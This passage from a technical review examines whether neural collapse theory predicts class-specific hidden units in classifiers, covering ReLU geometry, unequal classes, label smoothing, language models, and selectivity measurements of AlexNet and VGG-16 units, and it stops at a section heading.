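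The theorem doesn't determine how many units represent a class, or which ones. For example, rotating units 2 and 3 could turn the second mean into (0, 2, 0, 0), so that unit 2 represents class 2 by itself and unit 3 is inactive. One class could have a single strongly active unit while another has a hundred weakly active ones, as long as the two means have the right lengths.

Without the ReLU, orthogonal class means would not force class-specific units. The rotated means, one of which contains a −1, are still orthogonal, but units 1 and 2 now respond to both of the first two classes. Tirer and Bruna show that squared error with no bias gives orthogonal class means even when activities can be negative. With a free bias, it gives a simplex frame instead. The rotation argument applies in both cases, so what individual units respond to remains undetermined.

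The readout is also simple at this minimum. With equal-sized classes, a unit's weight to its own class is $K-1$ times as large as its weight to any other class, and has the opposite sign. With ten classes, each unit adds nine times as much to its own class's logit as it subtracts from each of the others. On fully collapsed training pictures, the correct logit is always positive and the others are always negative, so the raw logits are localist too, and no logit can be higher for a picture of another class than for one of its own.

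### Centred means can hide shared units

It is unclear whether this applies to the networks of Papyan and colleagues, because they subtracted the overall average before measuring the angles between class means. Subtracting the average from orthogonal means of equal length produces a simplex frame, so their measurements are consistent with class-specific units. But means that form a simplex frame after the subtraction were not necessarily orthogonal before it.

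Suppose four classes have the means (2, 2, 2, 0), (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0). Their average is (1, 1, 1, 0), and subtracting it from each mean leaves a perfect simplex frame. A ReLU layer could produce these means because none of their entries is negative. Yet each of the first three units responds equally to two classes.

In the model, the penalty on activity rules this out. The squared lengths of these four means add up to 24. If each class instead had its own unit with a value of 2, they would add up to 16. The centred means would keep the same lengths and angles, and a readout of the same size could give the same logits with suitable biases. The class-specific arrangement has a smaller penalty because less of its activity is common to all classes.

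Papyan and colleagues used weight decay, which penalises weights rather than activities. In practice, it may have a similar effect to penalising activities, but the theorem doesn't prove that, and the centred measurements can't show whether it does.

Dang and colleagues trained a six-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet18 on small image collections, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that the uncentred class means approached the predicted orthogonal arrangement. However, they designed these runs to imitate the model, adding an explicit penalty on the last hidden layer's activity that ordinary training leaves out. Their experiments show that real networks can reach the arrangement with this penalty, but are weaker evidence about networks trained in the usual way.

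### Classes of unequal size

Papyan and colleagues gave every class the same number of pictures, but in many real collections a few common classes dominate. In the signed version of the model, unequal classes distort the simplex frame. When activity is non-negative, Dang and colleagues proved that the class means stay at right angles and only their lengths change. The argument about shared units therefore still holds, so each active unit still belongs to one class.

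Under some losses, rare classes have longer means to make up for having fewer pictures, but this isn't always true under cross-entropy.

Below a certain size, a class loses its units altogether. For a training set of $N$ pictures, the mean of class $k$ is zero if its number of pictures $n_k$ satisfies

$$n_k \le N^2\,\frac{K}{K-1}\,\lambda_W\lambda_H$$

Suppose there are ten classes and 10,000 pictures, and both penalties have strength 0.001. The threshold is then about 111 pictures. If nine classes have 1,100 pictures each and the tenth has 100, pictures of the tenth class activate no units. Since the model has no biases, all ten logits are zero on these pictures, and the network gives every class a probability of 0.1. Recognising the tenth class would reduce the loss by less than the added penalties on activity and weights. Halving both penalty strengths would lower the threshold to about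 28 pictures, and pictures of the tenth class would activate units again.

If several classes fall below the threshold, their readout weights become identical, so the network can't tell them apart. Fang and colleagues described this effect in 2021 and named it minority collapse. If the penalties are strong enough, even the largest classes fall below the threshold and the whole solution is zero.

The experiments by Dang and colleagues were far from this limit. Their CIFAR-10 run with ResNet18 used classes of 1,000 to 5,000 pictures, while the formula, taken at face value with their penalty strengths, gives a threshold of 10.

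### Collapse without explicit penalties

The theorems so far are about the lowest point of a penalised loss. They don't show that training would reach that point, or that it needs a penalty to do so. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) instead follows the training itself in a network with one hidden layer, using gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and no penalties.

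The network starts with very small weights, which at first change direction but hardly grow. A unit's input weights turn towards the average input of one class, or the unit may end up inactive on every input. After a finite time, each active unit responds to every training input of one class and to none from the other classes. The units for different classes then stop affecting each other's training, and each group behaves like a small linear network trained on one class. In the long run, the activities for a class line up along a single direction but don't shrink to a point, so a unit can respond more strongly to one member of its class than to another, while still giving zero for the other classes.

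This is the most direct result on single units, since it derives their class-specificity from the training process. But it makes the very strong assumptions that any two inputs from the same class have a positive dot product and any two from different classes have a negative one. Raw photographs can't satisfy this, because pixel values are never negative, although Min and colleagues report that some simple real data comes close.

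With more than two classes, the theorem also requires each unit to start with a total response to one class that is more than twice its response to all the others combined, and with output weights that point nearly towards that class's label. It therefore shows that training can turn a clear initial preference into an exclusive one, but not how a unit with no preference would acquire one. The two-class version is more convincing because its condition on the starting weights is much weaker, and a random start meets it with high probability.

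### Assigning hidden units to classes in advance

Engineers can also impose class-specific hidden units. Before training, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Fixed Non-negative Orthogonal Classifier*, choose a random readout with no negative weights and with the weight vectors of different classes at right angles. They keep this readout fixed and train only the layers before it. For the same reason as with the class means, each hidden unit can have a positive weight to at most one class. Kim and Kim call this feature dimension separation.

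The effect on a hidden unit's gradient is easy to work out. If unit $i$ has a positive weight $q$ to class $k$ and no weight to any other class, then the gradient of the loss with respect to its activity is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = q\,(\hat{y}_k - y_k)$$

This is the gradient of the output unit for class $k$ times a positive constant, so training always pushes the two units in the same direction.

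Kim and Kim chose this design to reduce interference between classes when a network learns new classes in stages, and to improve training on classes of unequal size. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the activities in a simplified model end up pointing in the same directions as the fixed readout weights. If such a network had a school-bus unit in its last hidden layer, the unit's preference would result from the random choice of readout weights.

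### How well the conditions fit real networks

An ordinary network's readout changes during training, so its hidden units have no assigned classes. The theorem of Dang and colleagues applies only if the last hidden layer has non-negative activity and at least one unit per class, because each class needs a unit that is active for no other class. Many convolutional networks meet the non-negativity condition because they apply a ReLU and then average over positions, which keeps the values non-negative. Most transformers don't meet it because they pass both positive and negative numbers to the readout, so the theorem is no reason to expect class-specific units there.

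Exact collapse is also an idealisation, and being close to it doesn't guarantee class-specific units, because classes can share many units even when the average overlap between them is small. Suppose a network has ten classes and 512 hidden units, and each class activates 50 of those units equally. If every pair of classes shares a different two units, the cosine between any two class means is only 0.04, so the means are almost orthogonal. But each class has nine such pairings, so 18 of its 50 units respond just as strongly to another class. After centring, these means would form a perfect simplex frame.

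The theorem also applies only to training pictures. Mixon and colleagues say that activities chosen freely for a training set have "no hope of generalizing to a test set", because the model doesn't define an activity for any other picture. In the experiments of Papyan and colleagues, the ResNet trained on ImageNet fitted its training pictures almost perfectly but misclassified about 36% of the test pictures. By the nearest-mean property, a misclassified picture usually produces activity closer to the mean of a wrong class than to the mean of its own class. A unit that responded to only one class in training could therefore easily respond to other classes in the test set.

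A deeper problem is that the unconstrained features model doesn't use the pictures. It would predict the same class-specific units if someone shuffled the labels at random, provided the network could still memorise them. Hong and Ling criticise the model for this reason and study small ReLU networks with actual inputs instead. For a network with one hidden layer, exact collapse requires some weighted sum of the inputs to equal 1 on every training picture of a class and to be zero or less on all the others. This is impossible if the classes aren't linearly separable in the input, no matter how many hidden units the network has. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class but only 3,072 numbers per picture, so barring a coincidence in the data, such a network couldn't collapse exactly on it.

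Hong and Ling prove that adding a second hidden layer changes this. If the first layer is wide enough and no two inputs point in the same direction, exact collapse is possible even when the first layer's weights are random and untrained. The proof holds however the pictures are labeled. So the last hidden layer can have perfectly class-specific units even if the first layer has learned nothing. They also show that, with very noisy data, a small network can collapse on its training set and still make many errors on new inputs.

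AlexNet meets two of the conditions, since fc7 has a ReLU and about four units per class. But the copy that Gale and colleagues studied made far too many errors to have reached the stage at which Papyan and colleagues observed collapse. The theory therefore gives no firm prediction about whether fc7's units are class-specific, so finding out requires measuring them.

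## What changes with very many classes, or with targets that are not one-hot?

If class-specific hidden units result from a classifier's setup, they should change when the setup changes. With many more classes than hidden units, most classes can't have a unit of their own. Changing the targets changes what the output units respond to, but in some cases the last hidden layer stays exactly the same. Most of the evidence is about the geometry of the class means, and only two of the studies below looked at individual units.

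### More classes than hidden units

ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512 units in its last hidden layer, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. At most 512 classes could have a unit that responds to them alone, so at least 488 would have to rely only on units that also respond to other classes. The 1,000 class means can't all be orthogonal either, because a 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually orthogonal directions. The simplex frame that Papyan and colleagues observed would need 999 dimensions.

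Classes can share units without any loss of accuracy. In the earlier four-class example, each class activated a different pair of units and the network made no errors. With 512 units there are 130,816 possible pairs, so the same scheme could serve 130,816 classes, with each unit responding to 511 of them.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, worked out what replaces the simplex frame. They fix the length of every activity and every readout weight vector at 1 and divide the logits by a small temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss comes to depend only on the smallest margin between a correct logit and its closest rival. The best readout weights are then the ones that maximise

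$$\min_k\; \text{dist}\big(w_k,\ \text{conv}\{w_j : j \neq k\}\big)$$

Here conv means the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the other classes' vectors. So each class's vector should be as far as possible from any such average. Jiang and colleagues call this arrangement a softmax code. They also prove that, under some further conditions, the activities of each class shrink to a point and line up with the readout.

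In d dimensions with at most d + 1 classes, the softmax code is again the simplex frame. In two dimensions, the softmax code spaces the classes evenly around a circle. With d + 2 to 2d classes, one optimal arrangement places classes at opposite ends of perpendicular axes. For example, with 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions, 488 axes could have a class at each end and the other 24 a class at one end.

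If those axes lined up with the units, 488 units would each be positive for one class, negative for another and zero for the rest. But the distances stay the same under any rotation, so the theorem doesn't determine what a single unit does. The theorem also doesn't fit a standard ResNet-18, because the activations in its last hidden layer can't be negative, so no two classes can be at opposite ends of an axis.

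Jiang and colleagues found roughly the predicted geometry in trained networks, including one that had to identify 10,000 faces using 512 dimensions. But these networks had the fixed lengths and low temperature that the theory assumes. When the researchers used ordinary weight decay instead, on 30 classes with only two hidden units, the class means differed in length and were unevenly spaced.

Crowding also makes it matter which class gets which position, and this effect is more interesting for interpretation. All pairs of classes are equally far apart in a simplex frame, but in a softmax code some classes are neighbours and others aren't. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with two units in its last hidden layer to recognise automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs. The best arrangement has four directions, 90 degrees apart. In all five runs, cats and dogs ended up next to each other. When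 they fixed the readout so that cats and dogs were opposite, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with about 92% for the other two arrangements. One-hot labels make every pair of classes equally different, so the network must have learned the similarity between cats and dogs from the pictures.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. In training, the token that came next is the one-hot target. The model is therefore a classifier with one class per token, and it usually has tens of thousands of classes but far fewer hidden units.

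In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) looked for neural collapse in this setting. They trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by larger language models. The stories use 29,233 different tokens. The models had between 64 and 1,024 units in the last hidden layer, so even the widest had almost 29 classes per unit. They also varied the number of layers, the length of training and the strength of weight decay, and measured 230 models in all.

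Parts of neural collapse became stronger in wider models and with more training. Activities in contexts followed by the same token varied less, relative to the distances between classes, and the class means spread more evenly over a sphere. The class with the nearest mean also matched the model's prediction more often. But the readout weights didn't line up with the class means, and their alignment didn't improve in larger models. The average overlap between class means fell and then levelled off, while the overlap varied more from one pair of tokens to another.

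All these measurements are about class means. For individual units, a more basic obstacle is that the same text can have several continuations. More than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The model produces the same activity after those four words whatever comes next, so no unit, in the hidden layer or at the output, can respond always and only when a comma follows. The guarantee for softmax outputs also fails here, because the loss can't be below ln 2 for both of two different continuations of the same text.

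Wu and Papyan regard variation within a class as noise that should shrink. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, argues instead that language models use this variation to store information. That seems plausible, since two texts that both continue with "the" may need very different words after it. Abrahao also argues that a one-line identity about centring invalidates a family of claims about simplex frames, including some of Abrahao's own.

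It is easy to see how centring can mislead. Once someone has subtracted the overall average from $K$ class means, the results $m_1, \dots, m_K$ add up to zero, so

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k m_k\Big\|^2 = \sum_k \|m_k\|^2 + \sum_{k \neq l} m_k \cdot m_l$$

If the centred means have equal lengths, the average cosine between them must be exactly $-1/(K-1)$, the value for a simplex frame, however irregular the arrangement. An average close to this value is therefore no evidence of a simplex frame. One has to check that the cosines of individual pairs are close to it too, and in Wu and Papyan's models these cosines varied more from pair to pair as scale increased.

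### Targets other than one-hot vectors

Theorists often study other targets with squared error, which compares the logits directly with the target and doesn't need softmax. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) do this in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, using the unconstrained features model with activities that can be positive or negative.

They begin with one-hot targets and classes of equal size. Massion and colleagues use a 2022 theorem by Zhou and colleagues to connect the simplex frame, which squared error gives with a free bias, to the orthogonal frame that it gives with none. Let $\lambda_b$ be the strength of the penalty on the bias, and let $c = K\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}$, which must be below 1. The cosine between any two uncentred class means is then

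$$-\frac{\beta}{K-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lambda_b \le \frac{c}{1-c} \\[4pt] \frac{c}{\lambda_b(1-c)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten classes and $c = 0.5$, for example, the angle changes as follows:

| Penalty on the bias | Cosine between class means | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | −0.111 | 96.4° |
| 2 | −0.053 | 93.0° |
| 10 | −0.010 | 90.6° |
| No bias at all | 0 | 90° |

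This happens because one-hot targets don't average to zero. With ten equally common classes, the average target is 0.1 in every component. An unpenalized bias can supply this constant, so the activities only have to represent the differences between classes. As the penalty on the bias grows, the bias shrinks towards zero and the activities have to supply the constant as well.

The labels are the same in every row of the table, so one-hot targets alone don't determine the geometry. Only the last row is possible for a ReLU layer, because vectors without negative entries can't have a negative cosine. The means in that row are orthogonal. With a ReLU, the argument about non-overlapping units therefore applies, and each unit is active for at most one class.

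Massion and colleagues then allow any target vector for each class. If the bias is free, its optimal value is the average target. If the classes are of equal size, all activities of a class still shrink to one point. But the readout weights match the class means only after a rotation or reflection, and it remains an open question which sets of targets lead to a simplex frame.

Their most useful result about single units concerns rotated targets. If all the target vectors are rotated together, rotating the readout and the bias in the same way keeps the squared error and the penalties the same, without changing the activities. The best solutions for the new targets therefore have exactly the same last hidden layers as the best solutions for the old ones.

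With four classes, for instance, one could replace the one-hot targets with these:

| Class | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| B | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| C | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| D | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

These vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so they are a rotated or reflected version of the one-hot targets. No output unit is now specific to a class. The first gives the same value for every class, and each of the others divides the classes into two pairs. But the hidden layer doesn't change, even if its activity can't be negative. In a ReLU layer with no bias in the readout, the model still predicts hidden units that each respond to a single class.

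In this model, class-specific hidden units result from targets at right angles to each other, non-negative activity, the penalties and the missing bias. They aren't copies of class-specific output units. The argument doesn't apply to softmax, which treats each output separately and changes under rotation. Massion and colleagues didn't train any networks to test the argument.

### Label smoothing

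Label smoothing is a much milder change that engineers often use with softmax. It mixes the one-hot target with an equal split over all $K$ classes:

$$y^\delta = (1-\delta)\,y + \frac{\delta}{K}$$

With three classes and $\delta = 0.1$, the target for a chicken changes from (0, 1, 0) to about (0.03, 0.93, 0.03). The gradient at each logit is still the softmax output minus the target, but training now lowers the chicken logit on a picture of a chicken if the chicken output exceeds 0.93. The output units remain class-specific. With ten classes and $\delta = 0.05$, a unit that matched its targets would output 0.955 for its own class and 0.005 for the others, and have a class selectivity index of 0.99.

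Label smoothing affects the hidden layer mainly through the wrong classes. It favours equal outputs for them, which removes some of the information about how a particular picture resembles other classes.

In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) trained ResNets on three small image datasets for 800 epochs, using either one-hot targets or label smoothing with $\delta = 0.05$. Smoothing made the activities within each class cluster more tightly, brought the class means closer to a simplex frame, and made the activities and readout weights smaller.

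Their solution of the unconstrained features model explains the smaller size. At the minimum, for $N$ pictures in equal classes and at least as many units as classes, the correct logit exceeds every other logit by

$$\log\left(\frac{K}{s} - K + 1\right), \qquad s = \delta + \sqrt{KN\lambda_W\lambda_H}$$

Smoothing and the penalties add up in $s$. If the penalties contribute 0.001 and there are ten classes, the difference between the logits is about 9.2 without smoothing and about 5.2 with $\delta$ set to 0.05. If $s$ reaches 1, all activities and readout weights are zero.

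This solution again describes the geometry rather than single units. Massion and colleagues note that no one has proved the corresponding result for label smoothing with squared error. With a free bias, however, it follows from their own result, because the bias removes the average of the smoothed targets and leaves scaled-down copies of the centred one-hot targets.

Guo and colleagues also tracked test pictures that the network misclassified. As training on CIFAR-10 continued, the activities these pictures produced moved closer to the mean of the wrongly predicted class, so a unit specific to that class would become more likely to respond to them.

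### Separate yes-or-no outputs

Binary cross-entropy gives each output unit its own logistic function $\sigma$ and its own question, such as "is this a chicken?". For a picture of class $c$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(o_c) - \sum_{j \neq c} \log\big(1 - \sigma(o_j)\big)$$

The targets are still 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, but each logit now has to be positive for its own class and negative for the rest.

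Separate outputs require more of the last hidden layer than softmax does, because each class must be linearly separable from all the others together. Suppose the layer has just one unit, whose value $h$ is −1, 0 or 1 for three classes. Softmax can classify them all correctly, for example with the logits $-4h-2$, $0$ and $4h-2$. Separate outputs can't, because a linear function of $h$ can't be positive at 0 and negative at both −1 and 1.

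Even so, hidden units don't have to be class-specific. In the earlier four-class example, every hidden unit responded to two classes. The correct logit was 2 and the others were at most 1, so adding a bias of −1.5 to each logit makes the correct one positive and the others negative.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, compared softmax and binary cross-entropy when activities and readout weights have fixed length. They show that both losses lead to neural collapse at their minimum. In their account, binary cross-entropy reaches it faster because of its biases. Adding the same constant to every bias has no effect on softmax, but in binary cross-entropy, where the outputs are separate, it moves the threshold for every picture in the training set.

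How quickly the geometry develops also depends on the factor they multiply the logits by. With a factor of 64, all their models classified the training pictures perfectly, but the classes were less compact and less well separated than with a moderate factor. Perfect training accuracy is therefore poor evidence of collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) counts ordinary cross-entropy among the training methods that fail to reach collapse in practice.

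The choice between the two losses may also be hard to detect after training. One of the measures in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) couldn't distinguish networks trained with softmax from networks trained with separate outputs.

### What happens to single units

None of the experiments so far measured the selectivity of individual hidden units. In *Emergence of Latent Binary Encoding in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Sbailò and Ghiringhelli examined the individual units of the last hidden layer. They made this layer linear and added a penalty that grows exponentially with its squared activity. The layer then developed a binary code, in which each unit takes one of two values and the pattern of values identifies the class.

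The result makes sense if the penalty applies to each unit separately. The usual penalty depends only on the length of the activity vector, so it penalises one large value as much as many small ones with the same sum of squares. An exponential penalty penalises the one large value far more, which favours spreading activity evenly over all the units. Changing the penalty can therefore produce a heavily shared code in a classifier.

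Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) tested the effect of the targets most directly, in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*. They trained small networks with one hidden layer to sort 500 patterns of 500 bits into ten classes. All patterns in a class shared the same block of 50 ones, and their other bits were partly random. Some networks had ten output units and one-hot targets. Others had 50 output units, and the target for each class switched on 25 of them.

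A hidden unit counted as local if a gap of more than 0.05 separated its activities for one class from its activities for all the others. This included units that were less active for one class than for any other. With the distributed targets, up to about 10% of hidden units were local. Gale and colleagues had chosen these targets because they worried that one-hot targets would induce local units in the hidden layer, but they found far fewer local units when they tried one-hot targets. They concluded that local units were very unlikely in the last hidden layer of deep networks.

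This is good evidence that one-hot targets don't automatically produce class-specific hidden units. It is weaker evidence about ordinary image classifiers, because the networks tested had no softmax and most used sigmoid hidden units, which the theorems about ReLU layers don't cover. The two kinds of target also needed different numbers of output units, so we can't separate the effect of the code from that of the extra outputs.

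The inputs also mattered. When Gale and colleagues randomly changed some of the 1s in each class's shared block to 0s, the number of local units fell, reaching zero when about 40% were changed. The targets were the same, and the networks still classified every pattern correctly. Dropout, which disables a random share of hidden units at each training step, had little effect at 50%, but at 90% it raised the average number of local units from about 18 to 74. With only ten classes, this means that several units represented the same class, which Gale and colleagues interpret as a backup against the loss of any one of them.

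## How class-specific are the units of trained networks, layer by layer?

In trained image classifiers, hidden units tend to have stronger class preferences the closer they are to the output, but few if any respond to only one class. Different measures give very different estimates of how strong these preferences are. Gale and colleagues examined 2,239 units in fc7, AlexNet's last hidden layer, and found that two thirds had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but none was localist.

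### Precision, recall and informedness

The class selectivity index compares averages, so it doesn't show how reliably a unit's activity picks out a class. Three other measures address this by setting a threshold and checking which pictures activate the unit above it.

A unit's precision for a class is the share of its most strongly activating pictures that belong to that class. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues showed people the 60 pictures that activated a unit most strongly and asked what was in them. If more than 75% showed the same kind of object, the researchers called the unit an object detector. Gale and colleagues ran a similar test with ImageNet's labels in place of human judgements.

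Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class's pictures that activate a unit more strongly than every picture from the other classes, so it is 1 for a localist unit.

Informedness is recall minus the share of pictures from other classes that are above the threshold. Maximum informedness is the highest value across all choices of class and threshold. A localist unit scores 1 on this measure too.

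A unit can have high informedness even when most of the pictures that put it above its threshold belong to other classes, because each class is a tiny part of a thousand-class collection. Suppose that the classes are equally common and that a unit is above its threshold for 90% of school buses and 1% of all other pictures. Its informedness is 0.89, which is high. For every 100 school buses there are 99,900 other pictures, so the unit is above its threshold for 90 school buses and 999 other pictures. Only about 8% of the pictures above the threshold are school buses. For that share to reach half, the unit could be above its threshold for no more than 0.09% of the other pictures.

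### AlexNet's hidden units

Gale and colleagues recorded the responses of 233 channels in conv5, 2,738 units in fc6 and 2,239 units in fc7 to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that their copy of AlexNet had classified correctly.

In fc7, 1,487 units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Unit fc7.255, which responds most strongly to Monarch butterflies, had the best recall at perfect precision, 0.08. Its index was 0.90 and its precision 0.97, yet at least one picture of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs did. No unit in any of the three layers was localist.

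Which units counted as selective often depended on whether the index or precision was used. The table gives the top unit in each layer by each measure, with precision calculated over the 100 pictures that activated the unit most strongly.

| Layer | Highest index | Precision of that unit | Highest precision | Index of that unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| fc6 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
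| fc7 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Output | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Of the 100 pictures that most strongly activated the fc6 unit with an index of 0.93, at most one came from the unit's preferred class. An index that high would still qualify the unit as class-specific in many studies.

Part of the reason is that many hidden units are inactive most of the time. Martin compared four measures in small networks and found that two inflated the scores of units that respond to few inputs. Gale and colleagues give an extreme, invented example of a unit that is active for only one picture and therefore has an index of 1.

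### The Monarch butterfly unit

The responses of unit fc6.1199 can support opposite conclusions. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most strongly, 59 were Monarch butterflies, so its precision is 0.98, which makes it a butterfly detector by the 75% rule. Its class selectivity index is 0.92.

But the correctly classified pictures included 1,241 Monarchs, and only those 59 were above the threshold, a recall of just under 5%. The activations for the others were spread over the unit's whole range, from 0 to 95, and averaged about 39. AlexNet correctly labelled 72 Monarchs that didn't activate the unit at all.

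The index is high mostly because the unit gave exactly zero for about 83% of all the pictures, which keeps its average for everything except Monarchs down to about 1.6. Its average for Monarchs is 39, which is much higher, even though its response varies a lot from one Monarch picture to another.

Lowering the threshold includes most of the Monarch pictures, but also far more pictures of other things. Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold that maximizes the unit's informedness, at 0.82, over 99% of the pictures above the threshold were not Monarchs.

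They call this percentage the false-alarm rate, but their methods section defines that rate as the share of *other* pictures above the threshold. They can't have used that definition for their results. Their best unit by informedness, also a Monarch unit, scored 0.91 with a reported false-alarm rate above 99%. If over 99% of the other pictures had been above its threshold, its informedness could not have exceeded 0.01.

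Even with the other meaning, the figure seems slightly too high. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the other pictures, or about 65,000, were above the threshold. If all 1,241 Monarchs were also above it, about 98% of the pictures above the threshold would be wrong. Informedness doesn't depend on how rare a class is, so maximising it tends to produce a low threshold. With a thousand classes, far more wrong pictures than right ones are then above the threshold. The lowest false-alarm rate for any hidden unit was 96%, which reflects the rarity of each class as well as the quality of the units.

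Gale and colleagues conclude that fc6.1199 responds to an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. Martin distinguishes this kind of feature selectivity from class selectivity using the example of a unit that responds to visible collars. In a collection of cats, dogs and mice, the unit would respond to some cats and dogs but no mice, and there is no label for collars.

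This also seems the best reading of the butterfly unit. It is a poor detector but still informative. Only about one picture in 580 is a Monarch, yet Monarchs make up 59 of the 60 pictures that activate the unit most, far more than expected by chance. Very strong activity in this unit is therefore excellent evidence of a butterfly.

Gale and colleagues analysed only a little over half of the units in fc7, so they may have missed a more selective one. They also used only correctly classified pictures, which probably makes the units look more selective than they are. A Monarch that AlexNet misclassified is presumably less likely to activate a Monarch-preferring unit than one it classified correctly.

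### How the output units score

The 2020 study didn't apply recall at perfect precision or informedness to fc8, so it gives no standard for a good score on either measure. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) partly fills this gap for the same network. It measured recall at perfect precision, under the name "top-class selectivity", in the hidden layers, the logits and the softmax outputs.

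The hidden layers averaged below 0.25%, the logits about 5%, and the softmax outputs about 80%. The other measures also rose through the hidden layers. The mean index was 0.49 in conv5, 0.84 in fc6 and 0.85 in fc7, and mean precision over the top 100 pictures was 9.6%, 12.1% and 15.4% in the same layers.

Class specificity jumps between the logits and the softmax outputs, even though softmax has no trained weights. For the goldfinch unit, recall at perfect precision was 8.4% before softmax and 95.2% after it. This would be expected if the logits rise and fall together from picture to picture, since softmax removes any increase they share.

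The comparison also makes the low scores in fc7 harder to interpret. The goldfinch logit was among the best in fc8, yet its 8.4% is hardly better than the 8% of fc7.255. That logit was trained to represent goldfinches, and nearly all goldfinches activated it more than most other pictures. A few unusual pictures among 721,536 were enough to make its score this low. So a score of 8% doesn't by itself show that a hidden unit is less class-specific than an output unit. The averages are better evidence of a difference, since the typical logit scored at least 20 times as high as the typical hidden unit.

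The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of softmax output units that were localist, 10% in one passage and zero in another. Either way, most weren't localist, even though the analysis used only pictures that the network had classified correctly. The correct class must therefore have had a probability of no more than one half on some of these pictures, because otherwise every softmax unit would have been localist.

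### What people see in generated pictures

The 2020 study also tested activation maximisation. For each of 3,299 units in conv5, fc6 and fc8, five or six volunteers looked at a panel of 100 generated pictures and named any object, animal or place that the pictures had in common.

| | conv5 | fc6 | fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units for which at least 80% of raters saw an object | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
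| Agreed name matched the photograph that activated the unit most | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Agreed name matched the class with the highest mean activity | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

The last two rows cover only the units for which at least 80% of raters saw an object. Such units were 14 to 19 times as common in the output layer as in the hidden layers. When raters recognised an object in a hidden unit's pictures, it usually wasn't the unit's preferred class by either test. In conv5, where only 11 channels (4.3%) met the 80% threshold, the object never matched the class with the highest mean activity.

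Failing this test is not reliable evidence that a unit lacks class selectivity. About 40% of the output units failed it, including the toy-store unit, which has its own class by construction. All the participants judged that unit's pictures to contain no common object, perhaps because a toy store is hard to recognise in an artificial picture. A hidden unit with an unrecognisable picture might likewise have a strong preference for something without an obvious shape. The experiment left out fc7, the last hidden layer, so it provides no evidence about that layer.

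### Bus units in other networks

To see whether AlexNet was unusual, Gale and colleagues looked at supposed bus detectors in GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Other researchers had identified these channels with Network Dissection, which measures how much the region of a picture where a channel is active overlaps the region people have marked as an object. The channel counts as a detector if the overlap is more than 4% of the area the two regions cover together.

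Gale and colleagues took 100 pictures from each ImageNet class, for a total of 100,000, including 300 from three classes of bus. One channel in VGG-16 had an average activation of 157.6 for buses and 15.2 for everything else, and 53 of the 100 pictures that activated it most were buses. The highest such count among the channels they checked was 58. In the version of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the channel with the largest overlap had no buses among its top 100 pictures.

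"Bus detector" is too strong a name for these channels, but 53 buses in the top 100 is still a very large preference, since a channel with no preference would average 0.3. The VGG-16 copy was trained to label scenes, such as kitchens and forests, so its preference isn't simply a copy of an output unit for buses, though buses may help to identify some of those scenes.

### Class information through the layers of VGG-16

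Measuring how much information a layer's ordinary units carry about class requires looking beyond its most selective units. In *Prune and distill* (2022), Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues took 250 random units from each layer of VGG-16 and showed the network 1,500 ImageNet pictures. They then calculated the mutual information between a unit's activity and a property of the picture, which is how much knowing the activity reduces uncertainty about that property.

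Information about brightness fell from the first layer onwards. Information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer, and information about edges and corners in the fifth. Information about the picture's category stayed low for about half of the network, then rose gradually in the last convolutional layers and abruptly in the fully connected layers. The same network with random weights had no such rise.

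Muratore and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to distinguish ten categories using the activity of 100 units at a time. The classifiers' accuracy rose together with the single-unit information in the second half of the network and was close to perfect in the fully connected layers. Muratore and colleagues suggest that concentrating category information in single units helps a linear readout work. The results are consistent with this, but accuracy and single-unit information would also rise together if training made the classes easier to separate and single units became more informative as a side effect.

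Information about category can also rise without more class-specific units. With 1,000 equally common classes, identifying the class takes about 10 bits. A unit that is active for only one class provides just 0.011 bits on average, because it is inactive for nearly every picture, and that rules out only one class. A unit that is active for 500 of the classes provides a full bit, almost 90 times as much, despite its low selectivity index. Morcos and colleagues used mutual information alongside their index for this reason. The rise in VGG-16 could therefore come largely from units that respond to many classes.

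### Does selectivity always rise with depth?

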